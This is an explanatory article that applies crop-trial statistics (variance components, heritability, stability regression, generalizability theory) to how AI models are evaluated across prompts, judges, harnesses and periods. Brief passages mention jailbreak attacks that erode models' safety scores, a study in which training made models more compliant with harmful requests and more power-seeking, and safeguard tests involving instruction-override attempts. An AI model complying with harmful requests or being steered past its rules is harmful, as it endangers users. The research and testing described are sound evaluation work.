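In every crop, the largest interaction was the one specific to a site in a particular year, although in sugar beet all three interactions were small compared with the plot error. Spreading 12 plots over six sites and two years, rather than putting them all in one trial, would divide the error variance by 4.4 for winter wheat but only by 2.0 for sugar beet. Breeders therefore need estimates for each crop to choose the right design.

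Talbot found a similar pattern in UK grass trials. For perennial ryegrass grown for hay or silage, the components in the first harvest year, converted to the same units, were 4 for variety by site, 12 for variety by year, 75 for variety by site by year and 62 for plot error. Utz and Laidig also compared their estimates with a later UK study by Talbot, in which the variety-by-site component for winter wheat was smaller than in Germany. They suggest that differences in climate, varieties and trials, as well as error in the estimates, may explain this.

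Utz and Laidig's estimate of the variety-by-year component for winter wheat averaged 3.4 but ranged from 1.0 to 8.6 across overlapping three-year periods. A programme that relied on one such period could badly misjudge how much it would gain from another year of trials.

How much of the variation in a trial comes from variety depends on what breeders measure. In German winter wheat trials from 1983 to 2014, variety accounted for only 9% of the total variation in grain yield, according to *Breeding progress, environmental variation and correlation of winter wheat yield*. It accounted for 60–70% of the variation in grain hardness, loaf volume and some other measures of quality. A few trials may therefore be enough to show which wheat bakes better, but not which yields more.

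### How breeders allocate plots

Breeders often summarise precision as *heritability*, the share of the variance in trial means that comes from real differences between varieties. The rest is error variance. For winter wheat in Germany, heritability was 0.21 with a single plot and 0.84 with the official system, which used 216 plots per variety (12 sites, three years and six plots in each trial). About two-thirds of the remaining error variance came from the variety-by-year term, which more sites or plots could not have reduced.

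Utz and Laidig calculated that, for an average cereal, 1,000 plots at one site in one year are about as informative as one plot at each of two sites. Their formula gives a heritability of 0.32 for the 1,000 plots and 0.29 for the two. One plot at each of three sites gives 0.36, which is higher than for the 1,000 plots.

For a fixed number of trials, the best ratio of sites to years is V(GS)/V(GY), because it minimises V(GS)/*s* + V(GY)/*y*. The winter wheat components give a ratio of 0.65, which means more years than sites. Breeders use more sites than years instead, because each extra year delays the release of a good variety. Yan notes that most registration committees for crop varieties require two or three years of trials, so organisers can vary little except the number of plots and sometimes the number of sites.

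Talbot calculated how far one ryegrass variety had to outyield another before chance became an unlikely explanation, using a threshold that equal varieties would exceed in 2.5% of cases. With seven sites, one year and two plots per site, the threshold was 11.2%. Adding a third plot per site lowered it to 11.0%. With two plots per site, adding four more sites instead lowered it to 10.3%, and adding a second year at the original seven sites lowered it to 8.0%.

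The precision of the trials affects which varieties reach farmers. Talbot estimated the chance of rejection in the UK tests for a ryegrass variety whose true yield is 5% above the acceptance standard on each of the four measures. The chance was 37% with seven sites, one year and two plots, and 18% with eleven sites over two years.

Yan applied similar reasoning to oat trials in Ontario, where the rules required four plots of each variety per site. He found that judging varieties at a single site did take about four plots on average. But breeders choose varieties on their average over several sites, which also averages out the plot error. For that purpose one plot per site was roughly enough, and Yan recommended two. At 40 to 50 Canadian dollars a plot, a trial of 30 varieties at ten sites costs 48,000 to 60,000 dollars with four plots of each variety per site, and half that with two. In three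 of the five years Yan studied, the Ontario trials used too few sites by his standard. In 2017, for example, they had five and needed about nine.

Organisers have reasons not to reduce replication too far. Two of the trials outside Ontario failed to distinguish the varieties at all, and Talbot warns that with fewer than two plots organisers lose their internal check on how well a trial has gone. Yan also analysed each year separately, so his figures cannot be used to estimate how much the varieties' ranking would change in another year.

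If a country has several growing regions, organisers must also divide the sites among them. *Optimizing the allocation of trials to sub-regions in multi-environment crop variety testing* (2020) develops a method for this and applies it to variance components from maize trials in five regions of India. An AI developer could use the same kind of calculation to divide a testing budget among contexts, periods and repeated answers, but would need variance components measured on AI systems.

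### What counts as a season for an AI system

Talbot attributes differences between years mainly to weather, but also to disease levels and changes in farming practice that affect all sites. By analogy, a season for an AI system is a period in which its users, connected tools, world events and methods of attack stay roughly the same. Its length depends on how fast these conditions change. A new season may begin within a day if someone publishes a new way of tricking models into breaking their rules.

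The three interactions have counterparts too. One model may be better than another in Spanish in every period, which corresponds to a variety-by-site effect. A new attack that works on only one of the models changes the comparison in every language, like a wet summer that favours resistant varieties everywhere. A change in one country's tax law may favour the model with more recent knowledge, but only among that country's accountants. Testing in more contexts this month would average out the Spanish advantage and the effect of the tax law. The effect of the attack would remain because it applies in every context, just as the variety-by-year term stayed at 4 however many sites the breeder used.

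Counting every week as a new season would be another case of false replication. Use of ChatGPT varies from week to week, but many of the same users, tools and events carry over. If the effects of neighbouring weeks on the comparison have a correlation of 0.5, then by the formula for grouped questions, four weeks contain only about as much information as 4/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6 independent seasons.

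The variance formula treats the years in a trial as random draws from the years in which farmers will grow the variety, and a steady trend violates that assumption. If users give models longer tasks every month, all the past periods will have shorter tasks than the next one. Averaging more past periods will make the result more precise without making it a better forecast.

Unlike breeders, who cannot grow a new variety in last year's weather, AI developers can give this year's model the questions that people asked last year. Before releasing either of two models, a developer could compare them on questions from several past periods to estimate how much the difference between them varies over time. This test would still not show how people change their behaviour in response to a new model.

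### When models are replaced too quickly

One objection is that developers replace their models before they can test them over several seasons. Breeders have a milder version of this problem. In Irish barley trials from 1901 to 1906, recorded in agridat's *Multi-environment trial of barley*, only two of the seven varieties, Archer and Goldthorpe, were tested every year. The organisers dropped some of the others as inferior and added some later. The official German trials tested a new variety for three years at most. In both countries the trials continued while the varieties in them changed.

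Successive versions of an AI model could share a series in the same way. In each period, the developer would test the new version, its predecessor and at least one unchanged control model in the same contexts. The developer could then compare two versions from different periods by subtracting the control's score in the same period from each version's score. This adds the control's variation, so the variance can be up to twice that of a direct comparison in one period. Talbot warns that the method loses much of its benefit when a single variety provides the main link between years, which is a reason to keep several controls.

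Overlap also helps separate the effect of better varieties from that of better conditions. Piepho's lecture gives estimates for German winter wheat at two levels of farming intensity. At one of them, a variety yielded 0.82 decitonnes per hectare more for each year later it entered the trials. The trend common to all varieties was −0.20 a year, with a standard error of 0.11. Analysts could not have told these trends apart without varieties that appeared in several years. An AI developer has the same difficulty if scores rise from one version to the next while users' questions become easier.

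A shared series of trials can also show how much results usually shift between periods, even for a version tested in only one period. In *A Bayesian Updating Framework for Long-term Multi-Environment Trial Data in Plant Breeding*, Bark, Malik and colleagues (2026) developed a way to build up this knowledge over time. They divided about two decades of rice trials in Bangladesh, in which new varieties were added over time, into five successive periods. They used the variance components estimated in each period as the starting assumptions for the next. This addresses a weakness of the standard method, which often estimates a small component as exactly zero and so ignores that source of error.

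Suppose earlier versions of an AI model had a version-by-period variance of 4 squared percentage points. Even with unlimited testing in one period, the difference between a new version and its predecessor would have a standard error of at least √(2 × 4), or about 2.8 points. A lead of 3 points could easily disappear in the next period, while a lead of 8 would probably last.

This reasoning assumes that the new version is about as sensitive to changing conditions as earlier versions were. That may not be true of a model with new abilities or tools, just as the variety in Yates and Cochran's example responded differently to fertility. The developer would then need results for that version from several periods.

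The control can also become unreliable without changing. *Reanalyses of the historical series of UK variety trials* found that when a disease overcomes a variety's resistance, it can bias the estimates for both varieties and years. A control model can have the same problem once attackers learn its weaknesses. Its safety score falls, so a new version that nobody has yet learned to attack looks better by comparison than it will after a few months of use. The UK researchers suggest comparing plots with and without fungicide over the years to find varieties whose resistance lasts. An AI developer could similarly test the control on both old and current attacks to see whether only its score on the current ones had fallen.

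## Predicting performance in places not yet tested

The variance formula gives the typical size of an interaction, but a farmer choosing seed for one field needs to know which varieties will gain or lose yield there. Breeders therefore look for patterns in how varieties responded at the trial sites and use those patterns to predict yields elsewhere.

### A line for each variety

The best-known method fits a straight line to each variety's yields. Yates and Cochran proposed it in 1938, and Finlay and Wilkinson made it popular in 1963, so breeders call it *Finlay–Wilkinson regression*. The average yield of all the varieties in an environment serves as a measure of how favourable that environment was. In the notation of Piepho and Blancon (2023), in *Extending Finlay–Wilkinson regression with environmental covariates*, the model is

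expected yield = α + β*w*,

where *w* is the environment's average yield minus the overall average and α is the variety's own mean yield. The slope β is the number of tonnes the variety gains when the environment's average rises by one tonne.

Suppose three varieties grow in four environments, with these invented yields in tonnes per hectare:

| | Env. 1 | Env. 2 | Env. 3 | Env. 4 | Mean (α) | Slope (β) |
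|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety A | 5.6 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 7.0 | 0.5 |
| Variety B | 4.5 | 6.7 | 8.7 | 10.5 | 7.6 | 1.0 |
| Variety C | 1.9 | 4.9 | 7.9 | 10.9 | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| Average | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 1.0 |
| *w* | −3 | −1 | +1 | +3 | | |

To find a variety's slope, the analyst multiplies each yield by its *w*, adds the results and divides the total by the sum of the squares of *w*, which is 20. For variety A, the slope is (−16.8 − 6.4 + 7.4 + 25.8)/20 = 0.5.

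The lines for A and B cross where the environment's average is 5.8 tonnes, and those for B and C cross at 9.4. A is therefore the best choice on poor land, B on land in the middle range, and C on the very best land. The slopes depend on which varieties are in the trial. They must average 1, because the environment averages come from the same varieties, so A would have a steeper slope if the other varieties were less responsive.

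### Two meanings of stability

A breeder who calls a variety stable may mean that it yields about the same everywhere, which requires a slope near 0. Piepho and Blancon use the word this way, and variety A comes closest to being stable in this sense. Another breeder may mean that the variety keeps its rank everywhere, even though its yield rises and falls with conditions.

A variety with a slope of 1 can still change rank. B stays 0.5 to 0.7 tonnes above the average in all four environments, but comes second in environments 1 and 4. A variety keeps its rank only if its line crosses no other line within the range of environments where farmers will grow it.

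A variety can be stable in the first sense and still perform poorly. One that yielded 3 tonnes everywhere would have a slope of 0 and yield less than A and B in every environment. The slope also doesn't show how closely a variety's yields follow its line. Eberhart and Russell proposed in 1966 that breeders report the scatter around the line separately, since a variety with a lot of scatter is hard to predict whatever its slope.

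The same distinction applies to AI models. A model is stable in the first sense if it answers 60% of questions correctly in every language, and in the second if it beats its rivals in every language, even if its scores range from 50% to 90%. A developer choosing between two versions to release needs to know whether their ranking holds across languages, while someone who will use the model for medical questions in one language needs to know its score in that language.

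### Hidden factors

Two sites may both average 6 tonnes, one limited by drought and the other by disease, and favour different varieties. A single line can't capture this because it distinguishes environments only by how good they are. *Factor-analytic models* allow for it by describing environments with a few hidden factors. Each environment has a *loading* on each factor, and each variety has a *score*. To predict how a variety and an environment interact, the model multiplies the loading by the score for each factor and adds up the results.

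Suppose a dry site has loadings of 1 and 0 on two factors, a diseased site has 0 and 1, and a third site has 0.5 and 0.5. A variety with scores of +0.8 and −0.4 gains 0.8 tonnes at the dry site and loses 0.4 tonnes at the diseased site. At the third site it gains 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 tonnes. A computer finds the loadings and scores that best fit the yields, without any measurements of drought or disease, and the analyst then has to work out what each factor might represent.

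Using a few factors makes large data sets manageable. In *MixINN*, Potze, van Eeuwijk and Athanasiadis (2026) fitted a two-factor model to US maize trials in 212 environments. The model needed 635 numbers, whereas describing the variance of every environment and the covariance of every pair separately would have taken 22,578.

The number of factors needed varies. In *Multi-environment trials data analysis* (2025), Argaw, Fenta and colleagues analysed ten sets of Ethiopian trials of beans, chickpeas, wheat and maize, each with 8 to 16 environments. They chose two to six factors for each set, which usually explained more than 65% of the interaction variance. Two factors explained all of it in one set of bean trials but only 49% in another. Some pairs of trials had strong negative correlations, so varieties that did well in one tended to do badly in the other.

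A factor-analytic model cannot predict performance at a site that has never had a trial, because the site's loadings come from yields measured there. Finlay–Wilkinson regression has the same limit, because its measure of the environment, *w*, is unknown until several varieties have grown there. *Genomic selection using random regressions on known and latent environmental covariates* (Tolhurst, Gaynor and colleagues, 2022) therefore calls the variety-by-environment interaction in such models "observable" rather than "predictable".

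### Weather and soil in place of yields

To predict performance at an untested site, breeders replace the hidden quantities with ones they can measure there, such as rainfall, temperature and soil type. If the trials in the example show that *w* rises by 1 tonne for every extra 50 mm of rain and is zero at the usual 300 mm, a site with an expected rainfall of 200 mm has a *w* of −2. The lines predict 6.0 tonnes for A, 5.6 for B and 3.4 for C, so a farmer there should choose A.

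Real sites differ in dozens of ways, so giving every variety its own slope for every measurement becomes unworkable. With 45 varieties and 40 measurements, a breeder would have to estimate 1,800 slopes. Piepho and Blancon instead combine the measurements into one or two weighted sums and give each variety a slope for each sum. With one sum, the breeder estimates only 40 weights and 45 slopes.

Measured conditions explain part of the interaction. Tolhurst and colleagues analysed 204 types of cotton in 24 US environments in 2017, using 18 measurements of location, weather and soil together with hidden factors. The measurements explained 34% of the genetic variance, mostly crossover interaction, in which types change rank between environments. This is encouraging because crossover is the form that matters most to breeders. The hidden factors explained another 41%, mostly changes in the size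 of a type's lead that left the ranking the same. In 2018 trials, the correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.06 to 0.24 higher than with conventional regression models.

### Tests that hold out years and sites

A model that fits past trials well may still predict new ones badly. To check, researchers fit the model without some of the trials and compare its predictions with the yields from those trials, though the result depends on which trials they leave out.

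Hrachov, Piepho and colleagues (2025), in *Regression approaches for modelling genotype-environment interaction and making predictions into unseen environments*, tested predictions in two ways using rice trials in Bangladesh from 2001 to 2022. In the easier test, they held out one environment at a time and gave the model the weather that actually occurred there. The model could also learn from the same site in other years and from other sites in the same year. In the harder test, they removed all data from that environment's year and site, and supplied only the site's average weather from other years. They consider the harder test closer to real use because a farm is almost never a trial site and nobody knows next year's weather.

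The table compares the best weather model for summer rice with a baseline that ignores differences in how varieties respond to weather. The last two columns give the mean squared error for differences between varieties.

| Held out | Correlation, baseline | Correlation, best model | Error, baseline | Error, best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One environment | 0.618 | 0.638 | 0.753 | 0.708 |
| Whole year and site | 0.589 | 0.593 | 0.807 | 0.800 |

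The weather data reduced the error by 6% in the easier test and by less than 1% in the harder one. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers calculated the weights for the combined weather measures from all the data, including the trials they later held out. More complicated models did worse than the baseline in both tests. The best model also underestimated its error in the harder test, implying 0.626 when the actual error was 0.800.

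The gain may have been so small because the weather data explained little of the variation specific to one site in one year. That variance component fell by only 7% when the weather was included. The variety-by-year component almost disappeared, but the site-specific one was about 19 times as large to begin with. Hrachov and colleagues suggest that their monthly weather data missed the growth stages at which weather matters most, as well as local conditions in irrigated fields.

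Potze and colleagues tested prediction on a larger scale, using US trials of 4,683 maize varieties in 243 environments from 2014 to 2022. They held out all the 2022 data for testing, and 94% of the test records also came from varieties absent from the earlier data. They used a factor-analytic model to separate interaction from noise, then trained neural networks to predict each part from genetic markers, weather, soil and farm management. The correlation between predicted and actual yields within each environment averaged 0.41, compared with 0.38 for the best earlier methods.

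A correlation of 0.41 is useful for selection. The fifth of varieties with the highest predicted yields produced 5.8% more than the average of all varieties in the test. Choosing the top fifth separately for each environment raised the gain to 7.2%, so most of the benefit came from finding varieties that yielded well across environments. The test was easier than real use because the 2022 sites had all appeared in earlier years and the method was given the actual 2022 weather, whereas a breeder would need a seasonal forecast.

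The maize data also show that a good overall score can be misleading. One entry in an earlier competition on the same data had a correlation of 0.63 across all yields but only 0.16 within environments. Its predictions distinguished good environments from bad ones, which is of little help in choosing a variety for a particular farm.

Results from other crops are mixed. In *Reaction norm modeling of high‐dimensional genomic and environmental data improves prediction accuracy*, Acharya, Garcia‐Abadillo and colleagues found that weather data substantially improved predictions for winter wheat in North Carolina, though accuracy remained low for new lines in new environments. *Multi-environment Genomic Selection in Rice Elite Breeding Lines* reports that modelling the interaction between genotype and environment did not improve predictions for an untested environment.

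Years tend to be harder to predict than sites. *Multi-trait Genomic Prediction Model Increased the Predictive Ability*, a study of barley, reports that its better model predicted yield with a correlation of up to 0.41 when predicting one site from others, but only 0.32 when predicting one year from others. *Genomic Selection for Grain Yield in the CIMMYT Wheat Breeding Program* covers trials by the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center at Obregón, Mexico. Predictions there from one year to another had accuracies of 0.19 to 0.62 in irrigated fields and −0.01 to 0.49 under drought. An accuracy near zero means the earlier year was almost no help in predicting the later one.

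Farmers have tried such predictions too. Practical Farmers of Iowa (2021) describes a tool that recommends oat varieties for a grower's postal code. In the 2020 trials, its predictions of yield and grain weight were right at some sites and wrong at others. Five farms compared a recommended variety with their usual one, and Practical Farmers of Iowa found no difference in yield at three of them.

### Predicting AI benchmark scores

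AI developers have a similar gap to fill, because no model has taken every test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23% of the possible combinations. They predicted the rest with a method from recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. After a transformation that spreads out scores near 0 and 100, the formula is

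predicted score = overall level + model effect + benchmark effect + interaction from two hidden factors.

A breeder's factor-analytic model has the same parts, with AI models as the varieties and benchmarks as the environments. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each AI model's scores and predicted them, the median error was 4.6 points. The predictions ranked 84% of model pairs correctly on a given benchmark, and 92% of pairs whose true scores were at least five points apart.

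They also simulated the release of 27 new models, predicting each model's other scores using only data from older models and a few of its own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These medians count each known score as an error of zero, so for a model with 25 scores, ten of them known, the reported median is the third-smallest of the 15 prediction errors. The 4.6-point figure is therefore a better guide to accuracy.

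General ability accounts for most of this success. In groups of models tested on the same benchmarks, one factor explained 78–90% of the variation and the second added 6–13 percentage points. The data range from very small models to the most capable ones, so a method can score well by separating stronger models from weaker ones overall, much as the maize competition entry separated good environments from poor ones. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that the dominant factor in such data often stands for model size, and that a statistical model separating size from ability predicted held-out benchmarks better. This matters for staged release because a developer usually compares a new version with a predecessor of similar strength.

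### Tasks that no model has attempted

The two-factor method can predict a new model's score on an old benchmark, but not any model's score on a benchmark on which no model has been tested. In Tolhurst's terms, the interaction is observable but not predictable. Predicting scores on a new task requires features of the task, just as a breeder needs weather and soil data to predict performance at a new site.

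*Beyond Scores* (2026) uses the abilities that a mathematics question requires to predict whether a model will answer it correctly. It estimates the abilities of 41 models from 90% of a benchmark's questions and tests its predictions on the rest. When it compares a question that a model answers correctly with one that the model gets wrong, it assigns the first a higher chance of success 80–89% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. But the held-out questions come from the same benchmark, so this is more like predicting yields on new plots at a tested site than at a new site.

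*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) comes closer to predicting performance at an untested site, because its predictors are given only a written description of the test. In a small trial, seven doctoral students made 140 predictions with a mean error of 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for always guessing the average score. The paper's AI predictors did slightly worse on new data sets than on established ones.

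### Predicting behaviour

Most of this evidence concerns what models can do, but a developer also needs to know how they will behave, for example whether a model will comply with a harmful request in a new context. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measures a model's behavioural tendencies, such as answering confidently beyond its knowledge, and tests whether they help predict performance when a whole data set is left out. It uses these tendencies to predict success on tasks rather than to predict behaviour itself.

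In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) predicted how models behave. They used instructions, examples or training to strengthen one of 24 traits in a model, such as cooperation or power-seeking, and measured how the other traits changed. Three clusters of traits accounted for only about half of the variance.

When a model was trained on examples of a trait, the best predictor of the side effects was how the same training affected other models, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Simply instructing the model to show the trait gave a correlation of 0.58, and forecasts by the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 reached about 0.35. Some side effects were unwelcome. For example, training for cooperation made models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

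A method that worked on one model could also fail on a closely related one. When Hunter and colleagues used examples in the prompt to predict the effects of training, the correlation was 0.67 for the basic version of one model and 0.16 for its instruction-tuned version. These experiments mainly test predictions about what happens when a developer changes a model, which is like predicting how a new crop variety will perform. They give less evidence about how an unchanged model will behave in a new deployment context.

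### Conditions outside the sample

Predictions become less reliable as conditions move away from those in the trials. In the three-variety example, if the scatter around a line has variance *v*, the line's predicted value at distance *w* from the average environment has variance *v*(1/4 + *w*²/20). This is 0.25*v* in an average environment, 0.7*v* at the edge of the trials (*w* = 3) and 2.05*v* at twice that distance, where the standard error is almost three times as large as in an average environment.

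Even this calculation assumes the line stays straight. For an environment that averages 2 tonnes, the line for variety C predicts a yield of −1.1 tonnes, which is impossible. If a disease never appeared in the trials, the breeder has no data on how the varieties respond to it.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos found the same weakness in predictions of AI performance. Their predictions were worse for models with no close counterpart in the data, and worse for the newest models when the data came only from the oldest ones. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for caution. If an AI system learns that its surroundings have changed in some unspecified way, as when a medical system is moved to a hospital with different patients, its past behaviour in one setting cannot rule out any decision it might make. Knowing more about the change, or observing the system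 in several settings, can narrow the possibilities.

Breeders can reduce the problem by placing trials at the extremes of the target population as well as near its centre. A site much drier than the others also makes the effect of rainfall easier to estimate. An AI developer could similarly use predictions to find the contexts where the estimate is least certain, and test the model there before release.

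## Experiments that test AI models in several contexts

A breeder can predict yields at a new site only after growing the varieties together at several others. In the equivalent experiment for AI, researchers run the same models under several prompts, languages, sets of tools or judges, and estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. Several teams published such experiments in 2026. Most used statistical methods from educational testing, where scores also vary with the pupil, question and examiner.

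### Generalizability theory

A pupil's mark in an essay exam depends partly on the question and the examiner. *Generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, estimates how much each contributes to the variation in marks (its variance component). It then calculates how closely the mark would agree with the marks the same pupil would get from other, equally suitable questions and examiners.

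*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains how to apply generalizability theory to language models. The *object of measurement* is whatever the test should tell apart, such as pupils. A *facet* is a condition that could have been different, such as the examiner. Researchers estimate the variance components in a *G-study* and use them to choose a design in a *D-study*.

In a crop trial, varieties are the object of measurement, and sites and years are facets. Talbot's calculations of how many sites, years and plots to use for ryegrass amounted to a D-study. The main summary statistic, the *generalizability coefficient*, has the same formula as heritability, which is the variance between the objects divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance.

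Which errors matter depends on the decision. If a strict judge takes 10 points off every model's score, the ranking stays the same, so the *relative error* includes only interactions. But a developer who requires a score of 90 before release might wrongly hold a model back, so the *absolute error* also includes the judge's strictness.

Kishore illustrates the method with invented data, in which three models mark 120 pieces of writing by learners of English. Each model uses four versions of the instructions and marks everything five times. Repeated marks from one model with one set of instructions agree closely, at 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But the generalizability coefficient of a single mark is only 0.74, because other models and instructions would rank the learners differently. Averaging five runs raises the coefficient to 0.78. It rises to 0.88 when four marks are averaged,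 from two models with two sets of instructions each.

### An error that more questions cannot reduce

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied the theory to benchmarks in which one AI model judges other models' answers. The experiment covered 14 models, each with three prompt set-ups. Nine judges scored every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The questions came from three public benchmarks (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and a fourth set of questions that Anand chose because models' scores on them differed widely.

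With *q* questions, *j* judges and *r* runs, the error variance for comparing models is

V(MQ)/*q* + V(MJ)/*j* + V(MQJ)/(*qj*) + V(e)/(*qjr*),

where M stands for the model with its prompt set-up, Q for the question and J for the judge. V(MJ) measures how far particular judges favour particular models. Adding questions does not reduce it, just as adding sites does not reduce the variety-by-year term in a crop trial.

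On MT-Bench, Anand's results imply a variance of 0.044 between models, 0.286 for model by question and about 0.029 for model by judge. The model-by-judge term is only about 3% of the total variation, but it stays at 0.029 with a single judge, while averaging over 30 questions reduces the model-by-question term to less than 0.01. The total error variance is then about 0.052, which gives a generalizability coefficient of 0.044/(0.044 + 0.052) = 0.46. With one judge and unlimited questions, the coefficient would reach at most 0.044/(0.044 + 0.029) = 0.60.

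Researchers conventionally want a coefficient of at least 0.8. The table shows the highest coefficient possible with one judge and unlimited questions, and the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 with 30 questions and three runs.

| Question set | Limit, all nine judges | Limit, six current judges | Judges needed, all nine | Judges needed, six current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
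| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| Anand's selection | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |

The panel of nine includes a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate of another judge from a different provider. Anand considers the six current models the better guide. Any panel has a limit, but how high that limit is depends on the panel's judges.

How judges score also matters. When Anand replaced a general scoring guide with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers, the limit on matched data rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3. Asking judges which of two answers was better nearly removed the problem and gave a limit of 0.986 in a smaller experiment. But a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. Showing each pair in both orders corrects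 for this, much as Student's ABBA layout balanced a slope in the soil.

Anand also estimated how often a single judge would reverse a ranking. For neighbouring models among the true top ten, the chance was 45–49%, but such models differ by only about 0.01 points, so a wrong order does little harm. The 17 improvements on MT-Bench that Anand collected from published papers are more concerning. Their median was 0.17 points on the 0–5 scale, and all were smaller than 0.54, the smallest difference that one judge could reliably detect with the benchmark's full 80 questions. Some may still be real, particularly since Anand's general scoring guide is less precise than the benchmark's own.

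An interaction between model and judge, such as a judge's preference for one model, is measurement error, like that from a faulty scale at harvest. It doesn't affect users' experience of the model, so the developer should average it out across judges. The developer should report interactions between model and language separately, because users will notice them, as Spanish speakers will if a model does worse in Spanish.

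### Prompts, tools and tasks

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, separated the sources of error in an absolute safety score. Four models answered prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and three judges rated each of 141 answers as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the instructions. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 44% of the variance in the average safety score. Judges' disagreements about particular answers added 17%, and differences in how the wording affected each judge added 12%. The wording alone contributed less than 0.5%.

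According to Messing's D-study, using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many judgments. These results matter most for a claim such as "94% of answers are safe", because the judges' strictness cancels out when a developer compares two models using the same judges. The analysis does not estimate whether particular judges favour particular models, the source of error that limited Anand's comparisons.

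Messing measured a model-by-context interaction on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks for AI agents, which are models that use software tools. The data included 22,198 attempts by 17 models in six *harnesses*, the surrounding programs that supply an agent's instructions and tools. The interaction of model and harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. If the difference between two models in one harness is used to estimate their difference in other harnesses, the standard error is therefore at least √2 × 3.5, or about 4.9 points, however many tasks the models attempt.

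The benchmark's published confidence intervals reflect only repeated attempts at the same tasks, and they do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models with neighbouring ranks. Intervals that also include variation among tasks and harnesses overlap for all 16 pairs. The order of neighbouring models in one harness is therefore weak evidence about their order in another, although the overlap does not show that any pair reverses.

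*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight models responded to changes that leave a question's meaning intact, such as typing errors, added quotation marks and rewordings. The team split the variance of right and wrong answers into variance between questions and variance between versions of the same question. These correspond to Miller's *b* and *w*, with altered versions of a question in place of repeated runs. Variance between versions made up about half the total for most of the six open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The team ran each version only once, so these shares also include ordinary variation between runs.

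These shares describe individual answers, so they aren't directly comparable with Messing's much smaller figure for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Messing found that the prompt's wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance, but that figure concerns the average over 200 questions and four sensible wordings. Many answers can change from right to wrong, and others from wrong to right, without moving the average much. In Messing's data, average accuracy varied only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four wordings.

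The models also reacted differently to the same changes. On average across six benchmarks, the most harmful kind of padding, such as added quotation marks or blank lines, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21.6 percentage points but GPT-5's by only 0.8. Rewording lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 points but did not lower Llama's. A single type of change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

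That figure includes small reorderings. If two neighbours in a ranking of six models swap places, the rank correlation between the old and new orders is 0.94. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave average correlations of 0.95–0.96 when the prompt contained worked examples, so these changes usually changed the ranking very little. Quotation marks and blank lines gave 0.63–0.73, which implies more reordering than swapping first and third place (0.77).

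In Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, the largest interactions were specific to individual cases. Sixteen models read transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons and rated seven aspects of the teaching, using several kinds of prompt. Hardy and Kim compared the ratings with an estimate of how much each teacher's pupils had learned, and divided the squared error among its sources:

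| Source of error | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Model | 7% |
| Prompt | 2% |
| Model × prompt | 2% |
| Model × aspect of teaching | 3% |
| Model × aspect × transcript | 19% |
| Model × prompt × transcript | 14% |
| Four-way interaction and noise | 24% |

In winter wheat, similarly, the largest interaction was specific to one site in one year. A school that picked the model or prompt that was best on average would gain little, because the best choice varies from lesson to lesson. Some of these shares are very uncertain, such as the prompt's, whose 95% interval runs from 0 to 58%.

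The ranking also depended on how success was measured. Models whose ratings agreed more closely with expert observers were no better at predicting pupils' learning, and were often worse. Counting only cases in which three models agreed often weakened the match with learning further. Adding judges therefore has limited benefit, because it averages out their disagreements but leaves any bias they share. Kishore built such a bias into the invented data by making all three models favour longer answers. A comparison with human marks revealed the bias, but the reliability checks did not.

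### Joint tests by national institutes

Laboratories that test food or water check one another through *ring trials*, in which each laboratory analyses part of the same sample. Government AI institutes can do the same with open-weight models, since every copy is identical. Suppose three institutes give two models the same test, with these invented scores:

| Score (%) | Institute 1 | Institute 2 | Institute 3 |
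|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 72 | 80 |
| Model B | 70 | 62 | 78 |
| A's lead | 10 | 10 | 2 |

Institute 2 gives both models lower scores, perhaps because its judge is stricter, but A still leads by 10 points. At institute 3 the lead shrinks to 2 points, which is an interaction between model and institute. The institutes would need to repeat the test to rule out chance. To find the cause, institute 1 could then score institute 3's transcripts. The difference would lie in how institute 3 ran the models if institute 1 also found a lead of 2 points, and in the scoring if it found a lead of 10.

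Joint testing began with a pilot in November 2024, when the institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A test of one model can show differences between institutes' results, but not whether those differences would change one model's lead over another.

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the second exercise, which used two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Institutes from nine jurisdictions tested the models' safeguards in ten languages, using requests involving crime, privacy and copyright, and attempts to override the models' instructions. The report calls the models A and B without identifying which is which. On average, 85.1% of A's responses and 73.7% of B's were acceptable. Both models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, by no more than about 10–15%.

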